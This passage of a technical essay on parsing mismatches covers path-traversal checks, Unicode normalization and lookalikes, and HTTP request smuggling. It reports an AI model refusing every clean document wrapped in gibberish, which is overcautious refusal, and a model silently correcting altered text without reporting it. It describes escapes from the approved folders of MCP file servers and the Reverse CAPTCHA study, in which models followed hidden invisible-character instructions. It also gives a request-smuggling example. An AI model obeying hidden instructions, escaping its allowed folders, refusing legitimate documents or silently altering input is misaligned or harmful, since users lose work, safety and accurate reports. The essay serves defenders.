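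The number of times a path should be decoded depends on the interface. A file name in a JSON tool call needs one round of JSON decoding and no percent-decoding, while a file address written as a URL needs its percent escapes decoded once. Decoding repeatedly until nothing changes can select the wrong file. If a file's real name is `50%20off.txt`, repeated decoding turns it into `50 off.txt`.

A filter has to reject malformed text rather than treat it as text that matches no rule. A security bulletin from Istio (2026), a system for managing traffic between services, describes a flaw in Envoy, the proxy Istio uses. One of Envoy's pattern matchers treated header bytes that were not valid UTF-8 as a non-match. Under a policy that blocked only requests that matched a pattern, a malformed request could therefore get through.

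A program should let the operating system resolve a path, because editing the path's text can give a different answer. On Windows, `a/../b` opens `b` even if `a` doesn't exist, while Unix first follows `a`. If `a` is a symbolic link to a folder elsewhere, `..` leads to the parent of that folder, as Neil's account of path lookup implies. A program that deletes `a/..` from the text would then check one file and open another.

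The same choice arises for tools that models use. Many of these tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tool servers. Model Context Protocol's *path_security* documents three functions in the standard's Python library. `contains_path_traversal` counts the steps up and down in the text of a path, but according to the documentation it doesn't model conversions such as Windows removing trailing dots and spaces from a name. `is_absolute_path` detects absolute paths, which are dangerous because Python silently discards the base folder when a program joins an absolute path to it. `safe_join`, the most thorough of the three, refuses absolute paths, resolves the joined path through the operating system and then checks that the result is still under the base folder.

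The containment check has to compare whole folder names. `/srv/menus-2019` begins with `/srv/menus`, but they are separate folders. MITRE's example avoids confusing such folders because its prefix ends with a slash.

It is also safer to list permitted locations than forbidden ones, because a path with an unexpected spelling matches neither list, and only the list of permitted locations will then cause it to be refused. Envoy Gateway, which configures Envoy proxies, had this problem in 2026. It used a list of forbidden locations in a check that was supposed to stop user-submitted Lua programs from reading critical files. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-53713* (2026), the check didn't collapse repeated slashes, which Linux treats as one, so paths containing them didn't match the list and a submitted program could read credentials.

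Envoy Gateway versions 1.7.4 and 1.8.1 collapse the slashes and reject any path with a segment of one or two dots. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-60685* (2026) describes these changes but names a different product, Envoy's AI Gateway. Both changes still work on the text of the path, so they protect only against spellings that someone has anticipated. This case did not involve a language model. Istio's bulletin includes three more fixes for web paths with embedded parameters, which could bypass access rules or make Envoy and the application behind it interpret a path differently. Programmers are evidently still making these mistakes about 25 years after IIS.

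### Opening the file that was checked

Even a correct check can become outdated before the program opens the file. Suppose a tool resolves `/safe_dir/menu.txt`, finds an ordinary file and approves the request. If another program then replaces `menu.txt` with a symbolic link, the tool opens whatever the link points to. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. MITRE's corrected Java program allows this race because it resolves the path once for the check and again for the value it returns.

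To win the race, an attacker must be able to change the folder while the tool is running. Neil notes that computers with several users are now uncommon, but that attackers can get access in other ways. For example, an unpacking program may extract a symbolic link from an archive, or a container may give untrusted code access to part of the file system. An assistant that runs downloaded code in the same folder as its file tool would be similarly exposed.

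The remedy is to open the file first, then check and read it through its handle instead of its name. A file handle is the operating system's reference to an open file, and it keeps referring to that file even if someone renames it or puts another in its place. Most modern systems can also open a file relative to a folder's handle, and Linux has an option that refuses any lookup leading outside that folder, as a proposal for Go explains. With this option, the operating system enforces the boundary during the lookup, which leaves no gap between check and use.

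Go 1.24, released in 2025, packages this approach as `os.Root`. It permits `..` and symbolic links that stay inside the folder, and refuses those that leave it. But according to Go's documentation, it doesn't block device files, special files under `/proc`, or Linux bind mounts, which make one folder appear inside another. Neil adds that the race remains when Go runs on JavaScript's file interface, and that paths with many folders can take much longer to open.

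The MCP library's `safe_join` returns a path rather than an open file. Its documentation warns that someone could replace a folder with a symbolic link before the caller opens that path. If other programs may change the files, it recommends using either the `O_NOFOLLOW` flag or the operating system's confinement features. On Linux, the flag rejects a link only in the last part of the path, so the confinement features protect better against a replaced folder.

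The guard can also use handles to check café.txt against a list of protected files. On Unix-like systems, a device number and an inode number together identify a file, so the guard can look up the protected name and the requested name and compare these numbers instead of the spellings. It then treats two spellings as the same file only when the file system does, so it would refuse to delete either spelling on HFS+ but only the listed one on ext4. However, Unix deletes a file by name, not by handle, so the name could come to refer to a different file in the brief time between the comparison and the deletion. Read-only permissions are a stronger protection for files that nobody should delete.

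An operating-system sandbox restricts a whole process, whatever path it tries to open. File permissions are one form of sandbox. In 2000, CERT advised IIS administrators to set them so that the web server's account could not reach anything outside the web folders. Today a team can also run a file tool in a container that holds only the folders the tool needs. If the path check fails, the damage is limited to what the sandbox allows the tool to reach. A sandbox can't determine which of the accessible files the user meant, so the tool still needs its own check.

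### File tools that models use

Two flaws in Anthropic's filesystem MCP server are a direct test of whether the older lesson applies. The server lets a model list, read and write files, but only in folders the user has approved. *EscapeRoute*, by Beber, the researcher who found the flaws, describes how both let requests reach outside those folders.

CVE-2025-53110 was an error in comparing folder names. The server accepted any path that began with the path of an approved folder, so it also accepted neighboring folders whose names began with the approved folder's name.

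CVE-2025-53109 involved symbolic links. The server did resolve each link and raise an error if the target was outside the approved folders, but it mishandled its own error:

1. A new file doesn't exist yet, so the server can't resolve its path. In that case it caught the resulting error and checked the parent folder instead.
2. The same code also caught the error that the server raised when it rejected a link.
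3. It then checked the folder containing the link rather than the folder containing the target. That folder was acceptable, so the server approved the request.

The order of operations was right, but the error handling approved a request it should have refused. A safer design would check the parent folder only after a "file not found" error and refuse the request after any other error.

Beber reported both flaws on March 30, 2025, and Anthropic released a patch on July 1. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) rates the link flaw's severity at 7.3 out of 10. The demonstration assumed that an attacker could already create a link on the computer and that the server had greater privileges than the attacker. For the folder-name flaw, a request to list the neighboring folder was enough.

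Miggo's *CVE-2025-53110*, an analysis of the patch, explains that the new check requires a path separator after the approved folder's name. The patch also addressed a race condition when writing files. According to code comments reproduced on Glama's *write_file* page, the server first tries to create the file in a mode that fails if a file or link with that name already exists. If one does, the server writes to a randomly named temporary file and renames it over the old entry, which replaces a link instead of following it.

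This method gives the new file a different inode number, which can disrupt programs attached to the old file and lose some of its metadata. Glama's *Filesystem MCP Server* page describes an unofficial version whose maintainers changed this behavior for that reason. Because the inode number can change, a guard that compares inode numbers should look up its protected files again for each request.

A sound check can also fail if it is applied in too few places. In September 2026, Eve, an automated security researcher, reported a flaw in a different MCP file server (Eve, 2026, *iceener/files-stdio-mcp-server*). The server checked the folder where a search began but not every entry the search reached, so a search could return text from a file that the server would refuse to open directly. The maintainer had not replied to Eve at the time. The problem doesn't seem to be general, since Eve found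 that Anthropic's server rechecks every entry and that two other servers had equivalent protections.

The lesson of IIS applies almost unchanged to these tools. A language model may write the path, but ordinary software resolves it and opens the file. That software treats a path the same way whether it comes from a person, a web form or a model, and the repairs to Anthropic's server would make equal sense in a program that didn't use a language model.

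The model can't replace the check, either. In Beber's tests, Anthropic's model Claude reported that it had reached a folder not on the approved list and suggested that this might be a security vulnerability, but the server had already given it access.

Using a model changes how much trust a path deserves. Even when the user is trustworthy, the path in a tool call may come from a retrieved note or a mistake by the model, so the tool has to check every path as if a stranger had written it. A failure can also do more damage than it did in IIS, which handled anonymous requests under an account with limited rights. File tools often run with all the rights of the person using the assistant, and Beber warns that some setups give them even more.

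## Choosing a Unicode form for text and names

The two spellings of café.txt still differ after a team decodes the path once and rejects overlong UTF-8. The team can make them match by converting text to one Unicode form before comparing it. Unicode offers several forms, each of which discards some information, and a form that suits user names can ruin a formula or a Persian word.

### The four normalization forms

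Unicode distinguishes two kinds of equivalence between character sequences. Canonically equivalent sequences are different ways of writing the same character, like the two spellings of é. Compatibility equivalent sequences share an underlying character but may differ in appearance or use, like ² and 2. The four standard forms differ in which equivalences they remove and in whether they leave accents as separate code points.

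| | Removes canonical differences only | Also removes compatibility differences |
|---|---|---|
| Accents separate | NFD | NFKD |
| Accents combined with letters | NFC | NFKC |

To normalize a string, a program first replaces each character with its parts, so é becomes e plus an accent. It then puts multiple accents on one letter into a standard order. For NFC and NFKC, it then recombines letters and accents in nearly all cases where Unicode has a single code point for the result.

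The word "file" shows the difference between the two columns. Some documents, especially PDFs, store its first two letters as a single character, the ligature ﬁ (U+FB01), which takes three bytes in UTF-8.

| Form | Result | Code points | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As received | ﬁle | 3 | 5 |
| NFC | ﬁle | 3 | 5 |
| NFKC | file | 4 | 4 |

A component that searches for "file" will miss the first two. NFKC gives this string more code points but fewer bytes, and it can expand a single Arabic ligature into 18 code points. A component that limits input length should therefore measure the length after normalizing.

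Normalizing text to NFC or NFD loses little information. It removes differences in how accents were encoded and merges a few characters that Unicode defines as duplicates. For example, the ohm sign becomes the Greek capital omega, and some variant Chinese characters used in personal names become the standard ones.

NFKC and NFKD lose much more, and no program can recover the original from the result. Both turn 2⁵ into 25, and 1½ into 11⁄2. In mathematics a bold 𝐯 may stand for a vector and a plain v for its length, but NFKC converts both to v.

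None of the four forms changes ordinary capital letters, so a comparison that ignores case needs a separate step called case folding, which resembles lower-casing but is meant only for comparing strings. Lower-casing leaves the German ß unchanged, while full case folding turns it into ss, so that Straße matches STRASSE. Case folding loses the difference between Polish and polish, and its default rules don't suit every language. In Turkish, I is the capital of the dotless ı, but the default rules fold it to i, so ısı ("heat") doesn't match ISI, the same word in capitals.

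### Lookalikes and skeletons

Normalization doesn't help with most lookalikes. The Cyrillic а (U+0430) looks like the Latin a in most fonts, but NFKC leaves it unchanged because it is a separate letter. Characters or strings that look alike but have different code points are called confusables. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), usually known as Unicode Technical Standard 39 (UTS 39), describes how to detect them.

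The method relies on a data file that maps each character to a prototype, which is a character or short sequence representing everything that looks like it. To compare two strings, a program computes a skeleton of each:

1. Convert the string to NFD.
2. Remove invisible characters of the kind Unicode calls default ignorable.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype.
4. Convert the result to NFD again.

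Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are equal. The Consortium's example is the English word "scope" and a string of five Cyrillic letters, ѕсоре. Each Cyrillic letter has a Latin prototype, so both skeletons are "scope" in Latin letters. Text containing Hebrew, Arabic or other right-to-left letters must first have its characters put in the order they appear on screen.

Skeletons are only for detection. The digit 1 has the letter l as its prototype, so the skeleton of `plan1.txt` is `planl.txt`, and a tool that saved files under their skeletons would give two files with those names the same name. The Unicode Consortium warns against using skeletons to normalize identifiers and compares them to hash codes, which programs use internally and don't show to users. Skeletons can also change between Unicode versions, so two systems can exchange them only if they use the same version, and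 a database that stores them must recompute them after an update. Normalization is more stable, because Unicode guarantees that the normalized form of an existing character won't change.

The method both over-reports and under-reports lookalikes. Prototypes make resemblance transitive, so if X looks like Y and Y looks like Z, the method treats X and Z as lookalikes too. For example, it equates ı with i because the two look the same under an acute accent. But it misses two spellings of the Tamil word *shri* that look identical on some common platforms, because the resemblance lies in the whole sequence of characters, which the data can't represent.

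A different check looks for names that mix scripts, such as Latin and Cyrillic. UTS 39 defines six levels of strictness, from ASCII only to no restriction. The middle levels allow ordinary combinations such as Latin letters with Japanese, while the looser ones allow Toys-Я-Us. This check catches "paypal" with a Cyrillic а, but not "ѕсоре" written entirely in Cyrillic. The Consortium recommends a similar check for digits, since the Bengali digit ৪ looks like an 8 but has the value 4.

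It is more useful to compare a new name with names that matter, such as existing accounts or the tools a router can call, than to flag every string that has a possible lookalike. Many Latin and Cyrillic letters resemble each other, so the broader check would flag a large number of ordinary words.

### Where NFKC and the confusables table disagree

Two strings that NFKC makes equal can have different skeletons. An example is the long s (ſ, U+017F), which eighteenth-century printers used in words like "Congreſs". NFKC turns it into s because it is a form of that letter, but the confusables table gives it the prototype f because it looks like an f. The skeleton of "teſt" is therefore "teft", so a registry that checks only skeletons will not detect a conflict with an existing "test". If a later component applies NFKC, the new name also becomes "test".

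*confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, by the developer paultendo, lists 31 such cases in the Unicode 16.0 data, but most of them matter less than the long s. The last column below compares each character's skeleton with that of its NFKC form.

| Character | Number | Prototype | After NFKC | Do the skeletons differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long s | 1 | f | s | Yes |
| Capital I in special styles | 16 | l | I | Only if a program lower-cases the I first |
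| Digit zero in special styles | 7 | O | 0 | No |
| Digit one in special styles | 7 | l | 1 | No |

The skeletons usually agree because the table also maps the plain I and 1 to l, and the plain 0 to O. A program that compares skeletons therefore has only one real conflict, or seventeen if it lower-cases names between the two steps. The count of 31 is right for a program that looks up individual characters in the table. That count may be out of date, since the Unicode Consortium (2026) announced "significant revisions" to the confusables data for version 18.0.

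Neither table is wrong. In February 2026 the same developer, writing as Paul Wood, reported the conflicts to Unicode and asked it to document them rather than change the mappings. The report appears in the Unicode Consortium's *Accumulated Feedback on PRI #540* (2026). In a later post, *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two*, paultendo called the original framing narrow because few systems apply NFKC before looking for confusables. UTS 39 and Chromium use NFD, Rust uses NFC, and Django doesn't normalize at all.

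A registry can avoid all 31 conflicts by refusing any name that NFKC would change. The UTS 39 profile for secure identifiers also restricts characters that can't occur in NFKC text. If a registry accepts such names, the inventory of components should record which step comes first.

### The Spotify takeover and idempotence

*Creative usernames and Spotify account hijacking*, which Spotify published in 2013, describes an attack from some years earlier. A user announced on Spotify's support forum that he and a friend could take over other people's accounts. The forum's manager challenged him to prove it, and within minutes the manager's account had a new password.

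Spotify let people use almost any Unicode character in a username. To stop two people from registering BigBird and bigbird, it converted each name to a canonical form with a function from Twisted, a Python library. The engineers assumed that applying the function twice would give the same result as applying it once. For a name written in small raised capitals, ᴮᴵᴳᴮᴵᴿᴰ, it did not:

| Step | Times converted | Name used | Effect |
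|---|---|---|---|
| Registering the account | Once | BIGBIRD | No such account exists, so Spotify creates one |
| Requesting a new password | Once | BIGBIRD | The email goes to the new account's owner |
| Following the link in the email | Twice | bigbird | The new password applies to somebody else's account |

A function f is idempotent if f(f(x)) = f(x) for every input x. This matters in a pipeline because a component usually can't tell whether an earlier one has already normalized a string. If normalization is idempotent, each component can apply it again without changing the result. Percent-decoding is not idempotent, which is why decoding a request a second time made IIS vulnerable.

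The Twisted function followed a specification written for Unicode 3.2, which did not include the raised capitals. The specification converts letters to lower case and then applies NFKC. Its tables had no lower-case entry for the new characters, so the first step left them unchanged and the second turned them into ordinary capitals, which would become lower case only if the function ran again.

The function was safe under Python 2.4 because it raised an error for any character outside Unicode 3.2. A change to a standard module in Python 2.5 removed that error. Neither Twisted nor Spotify checked the input, so the Python upgrade broke an assumption two layers above it.

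Spotify closed registration for a few hours, then reopened it with a rule that a new name x must satisfy f(x) = x, where f is the canonicalization function. This rule was safe but strict, since it refused names like BigBird. The final rule refused a name only if f(f(x)) differed from f(x). Twisted fixed its function in version 11.0.0.

Each of the four normalization forms is idempotent, but combining one with another step can produce a function that isn't. Lower-casing leaves the mathematical bold 𝐁 unchanged, and NFKC turns it into B, so a function that lower-cases before applying NFKC returns B on the first run and b on the second. Applying NFKC first fixes this case. Unicode also defines a combined operation, NFKC_Casefold, that avoids rarer problems. Testing that a second run leaves the result unchanged for every code point takes little time and would have caught Spotify's bug.

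Two idempotent functions can still give different outputs for the same input. NFC and NFKC are both idempotent, but NFC keeps the ligature in "ﬁle" and NFKC replaces it with the letters "fi". Two implementations of NFKC can also differ if one library is older, because it leaves unchanged any character added to Unicode since. Components should therefore use the same form, and either share a Unicode version or reject characters missing from the oldest version in use.

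### Invisible characters

Some code points have no shape of their own. The zero-width joiner and non-joiner control whether neighboring letters connect, variation selectors choose between versions of a character, and tag characters form part of some flag emoji. NFC and NFKC keep all of these, but computing a skeleton removes them.

Deleting every invisible character will damage ordinary text. In an example from the Unicode Consortium, a Persian word means "a letter" with a non-joiner and "names of" without it. The usual Sinhala spelling of "Sri Lanka" needs a joiner, and many emoji, such as families, are several smaller emoji connected by joiners. Since Unicode 15.0, the standard profile for secure identifiers has excluded both the joiner and the non-joiner. A system that allows them should accept them only between letters where they affect the display, using the patterns in UTS 39.

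A program can instead look for invisible characters where they have no function. *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* (Freytag, Davis and Scherer, 2026) proposes a definition of misplaced characters for Unicode 18.0. The definition covers a variation selector that doesn't follow a suitable character, a tag character outside a valid emoji, and in most cases the same invisible character twice in a row. Under the proposal, software should show these as a missing glyph, the box that appears when a font lacks a character, instead of hiding them. Prompt injection is one of the reasons given for the change.

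The definition may still be too strict. In feedback on the new version, David Corbett objected that Duployan, a shorthand script, legitimately repeats some invisible controls. The Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0* revised the passages on variation sequences and security, but reviewers could still comment on the wording.

Some people want to put more invisible data into text. A 2026 Unicode Consortium paper discusses a proposal for two control characters that would carry declarations about AI. It also cites a method from C2PA, a standard for recording where content came from, that embeds C2PA records in plain text. A filter that removes invisible characters could also remove these records.

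### How models read lookalikes

A tokenizer works with code points or bytes, not the shapes a person sees. paultendo reports in *Your LLM reads Unicode codepoints, not glyphs. That's an attack surface* that OpenAI's tokenizers and those of Meta's Llama models apply no normalization. Anthropic has not published enough about its recent tokenizers for outsiders to know whether they do. No tokenizer in the comparison merges lookalikes, so a model receives different tokens for "scope" and its Cyrillic lookalike "ѕсоре".

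This made it plausible that a few Cyrillic letters could hide a contract clause from a model while leaving it readable to people. In *The new DDoS*, paultendo tested the idea in 2026 with more than 130 calls to four models, using a software license, a consulting contract and hospital discharge instructions. The changes ranged from three letters in a document to 57% of all lower-case letters. Some of the substitutes were missing from Unicode's confusables table.

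The substitutions almost never misled GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two strongest models. Both found all 23 scored clauses in the license, with or without substitutions. In the contract, the test altered words such as "not" and "without", where missing one would reverse the clause's meaning, and both models read all 70 correctly. They also correctly read all 28 uses of "not" in the medical text. With three substitutions, Sonnet mentioned an average of 22.0 of the 30 risk terms in the license, down from 26.2 in the clean version, but it mentioned 28.0 with twelve substitutions, so the dip was probably chance.

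The Cyrillic letters did make the input more expensive. A tokenizer has single tokens for common words, but it splits a word with a Cyrillic letter in the middle into several tokens because that spelling isn't in its vocabulary. With 57% of the lower-case letters replaced, GPT-5.2's prompt grew from 881 tokens to 4,567, which made the input 5.2 times as expensive. With only 16 words altered, the prompt grew by 9%. Sonnet's figures were similar. Developers could look for documents with an unusual number of tokens for their length, but text in many languages other than English also uses more tokens, so a fixed limit would flag that text too.

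Sonnet had a different weakness. It refused every document placed between blocks of lookalike gibberish, even when the contract itself was clean. GPT-5.2 handled these documents normally.

These tests are small, their author maintains a library that detects confusables, and both models have successors. The finding probably doesn't extend to every model or task. paultendo cites work by Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov on FinBERT, an older and much smaller model that analyzes financial text. When headlines contained Cyrillic substitutes, it failed to connect 99.1% of them with the right company's stock. Identifying a company requires matching its name, and the surrounding sentence helps less with that than with a missing "not".

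The more important result for a pipeline may be that a model can correct text without mentioning it. GPT-5.2 never reported the substitutions when its task was to review the contract, but listed all of them when asked whether anyone had tampered with the text. Sonnet reported them unprompted in four of five runs. So a model can normalize a name in a tool call without reporting the change. Code that runs after the model has to normalize and check the name again.

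### Hidden instructions and Reverse CAPTCHA

Invisible characters raise a different problem because a person reviewing a document can't see them. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, tested whether five models from OpenAI and Anthropic follow instructions written in these characters. The test used 30 trivia questions with hidden instructions to give a different answer from the correct one. It covered two ways of hiding text and four levels of help, from no hint to full decoding rules in the system prompt. With a control version of each question, this made 270 cases. Graves ran each model on the cases several times, with and without a tool for running Python code, which produced 8,308 graded answers.

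The table gives the share of hidden instructions that each model followed, averaged over all levels of help.

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

Tools make such a difference because a model can write a short program to decode the text instead of recognizing it. But the averages overstate the danger from an ordinary web page or email, because three-quarters of the hidden messages came with a hint. Without a hint, the models followed at most 1.1% of the hidden messages when they had no tools, and between 0% and 11% when they had tools. With both tools and hints, the rate reached 98–100% for the most susceptible combinations. Graves therefore treats the tests with hints as a measure of what models can decode, not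 of what they do spontaneously.

An attacker who controls only a document usually can't change the system prompt, so the hints matter more in systems where outsiders supply part of the trusted text, such as tool descriptions. Even without hints, the rates are high enough to matter in a system that processes many documents. Models that can run code need more protection.

The results also show that at least some invisible characters reached the models through both companies' APIs at the time, because models from both companies decoded hidden text. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has published advice for customers on protecting their own applications from one class of these characters. A team should therefore not rely on the provider to strip them. It can test a particular service by sending a harmless string that contains a joiner and checking what comes back, and it should repeat the test after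 an update.

### Choosing a form for each kind of text

A pipeline needs more than one Unicode form because some strings identify things and others carry meaning. The table gives a reasonable default for each of four kinds of text.

| Text | Store | Compare | Cost to multilingual text | Cost to emoji | Cost to mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New names | NFC, refusing names that NFKC would change | NFKC with case folding, then skeletons | Some names that mix scripts or need joiners require an exception | Refused under the usual profile | Special styles and raised digits refused |
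| Searchable text | The original | A separate copy in NFKC with case folding | Some different words match | Some different emoji match if the copy drops joiners and selectors | x² matches x2 |
| Source code | The original, unchanged | The programming language's own rule | None | None | None |
| Prose | The original, or NFC | NFC | Some variant Chinese characters merge | None | The ohm sign becomes an omega |

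A team can use a simpler rule for names that only developers choose, such as tool names, and allow only lower-case ASCII letters, digits and underscores. This causes little inconvenience, and the team then doesn't need skeletons. But even after the account takeover, Spotify concluded that limiting usernames to ASCII would be unattractive for a worldwide service.

A tool should normalize a file's name when it creates the file, but keep the exact spelling when it opens an existing one. Suppose a folder on ext4 contains the 10-byte spelling of café.txt. If a tool converts the requested name to NFC, it will look for the 9-byte spelling and either fail or open another file. A search can still offer the user every file whose normalized name matches.

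Programming languages normalize identifiers differently. Python applies NFKC, so it treats `ﬁle` and `file` as the same variable, while Rust applies NFC and keeps them separate. A code scanner that compares bytes will miss the match in Python. But normalizing the whole source file would also change string literals, which the program may need exactly as written.

### When to reject, convert, flag or display

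Rejection suits identifiers, because a wrong match can lead to a wrong action and the user can choose another name. A registry should reject a new name if it contains misplaced invisible characters or has the same skeleton as an existing name. The Unicode Consortium suggests a "soft no" that lets people appeal, which is sensible because the confusables data is deliberately broad.

A guard can safely block every name whose skeleton matches that of a forbidden name. Permitted names need exact comparison after normalization, because matching them by skeleton would also approve lookalikes.

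Conversion works when a component has its own copy of the text and nobody needs the original, as in a search index. It has to happen before any check, for the same reason as decoding. Converting lookalikes into Latin letters is riskier than normalizing, because it would turn Russian words into nonsense. The library behind the contract tests has a mode that changes only words containing Latin letters, which leaves Москва ("Moscow") unchanged but misses a word written entirely in lookalikes.

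In prose and source code, it is usually better to flag unusual characters than to reject the whole document, because the characters are often legitimate and rejection would discard useful text. Ordinary code should do the flagging, because it can find a Cyrillic letter in an English word or a misplaced selector every time, while GPT-5.2 did so only when asked. For text from outside, a team can remove misplaced invisible characters before the model reads it and keep the original for inspection. Graves likewise recommends removing only the specific patterns that hide text, not all zero-width characters, because Indic scripts and emoji use some of them.

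People who approve a tool call need to see any hidden characters in its arguments. The approval screen can show each hidden character as a labelled symbol and mark any letter from an unexpected script with its code point. It should build this view from the exact arguments the executor will receive, because a cleaned-up copy would hide the characters the person has to judge.

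## Fixing message boundaries, from HTTP request smuggling to chat templates

Two components can decode every character identically and still split the text into messages at different points. The receiver then attributes some of the text to the wrong sender, as Zoom's chat client did. Web servers have had this problem for more than twenty years, and their history is the closest precedent for chat templates.

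### One connection, many users

A large website usually has a front server, such as a cache, load balancer or firewall, that receives requests from browsers, and one or more back servers that answer them. To save time, the front server often sends requests from different users over the same connection. In HTTP/1.1, a 1990s version of the web's protocol that many servers still use among themselves, nothing separates these requests. Each request has header lines, a blank line and sometimes a body. The back server works out from the headers where the body ends and treats the next byte as the start of the next request.

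According to *HTTP request smuggling*, a guide from the web security toolmaker PortSwigger, most of the resulting flaws arise because the protocol has two ways to give the length of a message body. A `Content-Length` header states the number of bytes in the body. A `Transfer-Encoding: chunked` header means the body comes in pieces, each preceded by its size, and ends with a piece of size zero. Chunked encoding suits a server that starts sending a page before it knows the page's length.

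Kettle, in *HTTP Desync Attacks*, a paper from 2019, introduces the problem with a request that states two different lengths:

```
POST / HTTP/1.1
Host: example.com
Content-Length: 6
Content-Length: 5

12345G
```

Suppose the front server uses the first length and the back server uses the second.

| | Byte 1 | Byte 2 | Byte 3 | Byte 4 | Byte 5 | Byte 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | G |
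| Front server, using 6 | Body | Body | Body | Body | Body | Body |
| Back server, using 5 | Body | Body | Body | Body | Body | Next request |

The front server forwards all six bytes as one request. The back server reads five, sends its answer, and keeps the G as the first byte of whatever arrives next. If another user's request begins with POST, the back server reads GPOST and returns an error, because there is no such method.

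One stray letter only causes an error, but a longer remainder can hold the start of a request that the attacker wrote. In this attack, called HTTP request smuggling, the back server then attaches the next user's request to the attacker's. Kettle used it to make websites store other people's requests, including their login cookies, where an attacker could read them.

### Why the flaw kept coming back

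Linhart, Klein and colleagues first described the attack in *HTTP Request Smuggling* (2005). They sent requests with two conflicting lengths to products of the time and recorded which length each product used.

| | Used the first length | Used the last length |
|---|---|---|
| Caches and proxies | Squid 2.5, Oracle WebCache 9.0.2 | Microsoft ISA 2000, SunONE proxy 3.6 |
| Web servers | Tomcat 4.1 and 5.0, SunONE web server 6.1 | BEA WebLogic 8.1 |

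All nine tested pairings of a cache with a web server that made the opposite choice were vulnerable. One pairing combined Sun's proxy with Sun's web server, so buying both products from one company did not prevent the problem. Microsoft's IIS and Apache rejected such requests.

IIS 5.0 had a different fault. For some requests, it stopped reading the body after 49,152 bytes and treated the rest as a new request. A firewall in front of it still treated the rest as part of the body, so it did not apply its URL checks there. Linhart and colleagues used this to get a request past a rule meant to stop the Nimda worm.

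"HTTP Request Smuggling" concluded that the only complete solution was for every device to use the same strict parsing process, and that this was unlikely to happen soon. Some vendors did tighten their parsers. Nordstrom (2005), a developer of the Squid cache, credited the paper with starting a round of hardening in Squid.

Interest then faded until 2019. Kettle found that by then many servers rejected requests with two `Content-Length` headers, so the textbook example rarely worked. Few rejected requests with both a `Content-Length` and a `Transfer-Encoding` header, because the standard at the time told servers to ignore `Content-Length` in that case. An attacker could write the `Transfer-Encoding` header slightly irregularly, so that one server recognized it and the other used `Content-Length` instead.

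The obvious defense failed at PayPal. After Kettle gained control of a script on its login page, PayPal had its front servers reject any request with a chunked `Transfer-Encoding` header. Weeks later, Kettle split the header across two lines, and the front servers no longer recognized it. The attack worked again until PayPal applied a more robust fix.

Klein (2020), in *HTTP Request Smuggling in 2020*, found the same weakness in a widely used set of open-source firewall rules. Only one rule blocked his best attack, and it was meant for a different kind of attack. It searched for the version numbers that normally appear in a request, but not for HTTP/1.2, a nonexistent version that most web servers also accept. The project has since fixed this, but Klein, who co-wrote the 2005 paper, was still finding new variants that worked against popular servers fifteen years later.

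### Four ways to find the end of a request

The most recent large study is Kettle, in *HTTP/1.1 must die*, from 2025. It sorts the ways in which a server may determine a request's length into four kinds:

| Label | How the server finds the end of the body |
|---|---|
| CL | Counts the bytes stated in `Content-Length` |
| TE | Reads chunks until one has size zero |
| 0 | Assumes there is no body |
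| H2 | Uses the length built into HTTP/2, the protocol's successor |

Any two servers that use different methods for the same request can disagree about where it ends. A server uses the third method on a request that states a length when it fails to recognize the header or assumes that this type of request never has a body. The fourth method matters because many front servers accept HTTP/2 from browsers and then rewrite each request as HTTP/1.1 for the back server. Kettle considers this rewriting worse than using HTTP/1.1 throughout because it adds another length that can conflict with the others.

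Kettle found that request smuggling is possible when the front server sees no body and the back server expects one, because some back servers reply before the body arrives. Researchers had regarded this combination as harmless because they expected each server to wait for the other until the connection timed out. An auditor therefore shouldn't accept a known disagreement just because nobody has yet found a way to exploit it.

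Kettle mainly argues that six years of filtering had hidden the problem instead of fixing it. Firewalls had come to recognize the standard test requests, so those requests failed even on sites that were still vulnerable. Slightly altered requests revealed how much of the problem remained. One flaw inside the network of Cloudflare, which runs front servers for other websites, exposed more than 24 million sites. Cloudflare fixed it within hours. Akamai, which provides a similar service, took 65 days to fully resolve a flaw after Kettle contacted the company. Kettle and several collaborators earned slightly over $350,000 for reporting such flaws.

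Kettle concedes that all of these were bugs in particular products. The case against the protocol itself is that HTTP/1.1 separates requests so weakly that a tiny bug can let an attacker take over a website. HTTP/2 is more complex and also has bugs, but it gives the length of every message in a fixed binary field, and few of its bugs make servers disagree about where a message ends. Since 2005, each round of patches has fixed the known variants and researchers have then found others, which supports this argument.

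The remedy applies mainly to the connection between front and back servers, because requests from different users mix there. A browser's connection to the front server rarely carries anyone else's requests. When Kettle wrote, several products could use HTTP/2 for the back connection, but nginx, Akamai, CloudFront and Fastly could not yet.

### The current rules for conflicting lengths

HTTP/1.1 remains in use, and its standard has become stricter. IETF's *RFC 9112*, from the body that maintains internet protocols, gives a server these rules for requests:

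| The request has | What the server must do |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of length header | Reject it or use `Transfer-Encoding` alone, and close the connection after responding in either case |
| Only `Content-Length`, with different values | Reject it and close the connection |
| Only `Content-Length`, with the same value repeated | Use that value |
| A `Transfer-Encoding` that doesn't end with chunked | Reject it and close the connection |
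| Neither header | Treat the body as empty |
| Fewer bytes than `Content-Length` states | Treat it as incomplete and close the connection |

The textbook request falls under the second rule, so a server that follows the standard never has to choose between 6 and 5. Closing the connection matters as much as rejecting the request, because bytes left on an open connection could be read as the start of someone else's request. The last rule has a counterpart in streamed tool calls that stop partway.

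The first rule still leaves servers a choice because some early programs sent a chunked body along with an estimated `Content-Length`, so that the receiver could show a progress bar. To accommodate these programs, the standard let one header override the other instead of forbidding the combination. A proxy that forwards such a request now has to remove the `Content-Length` header first.

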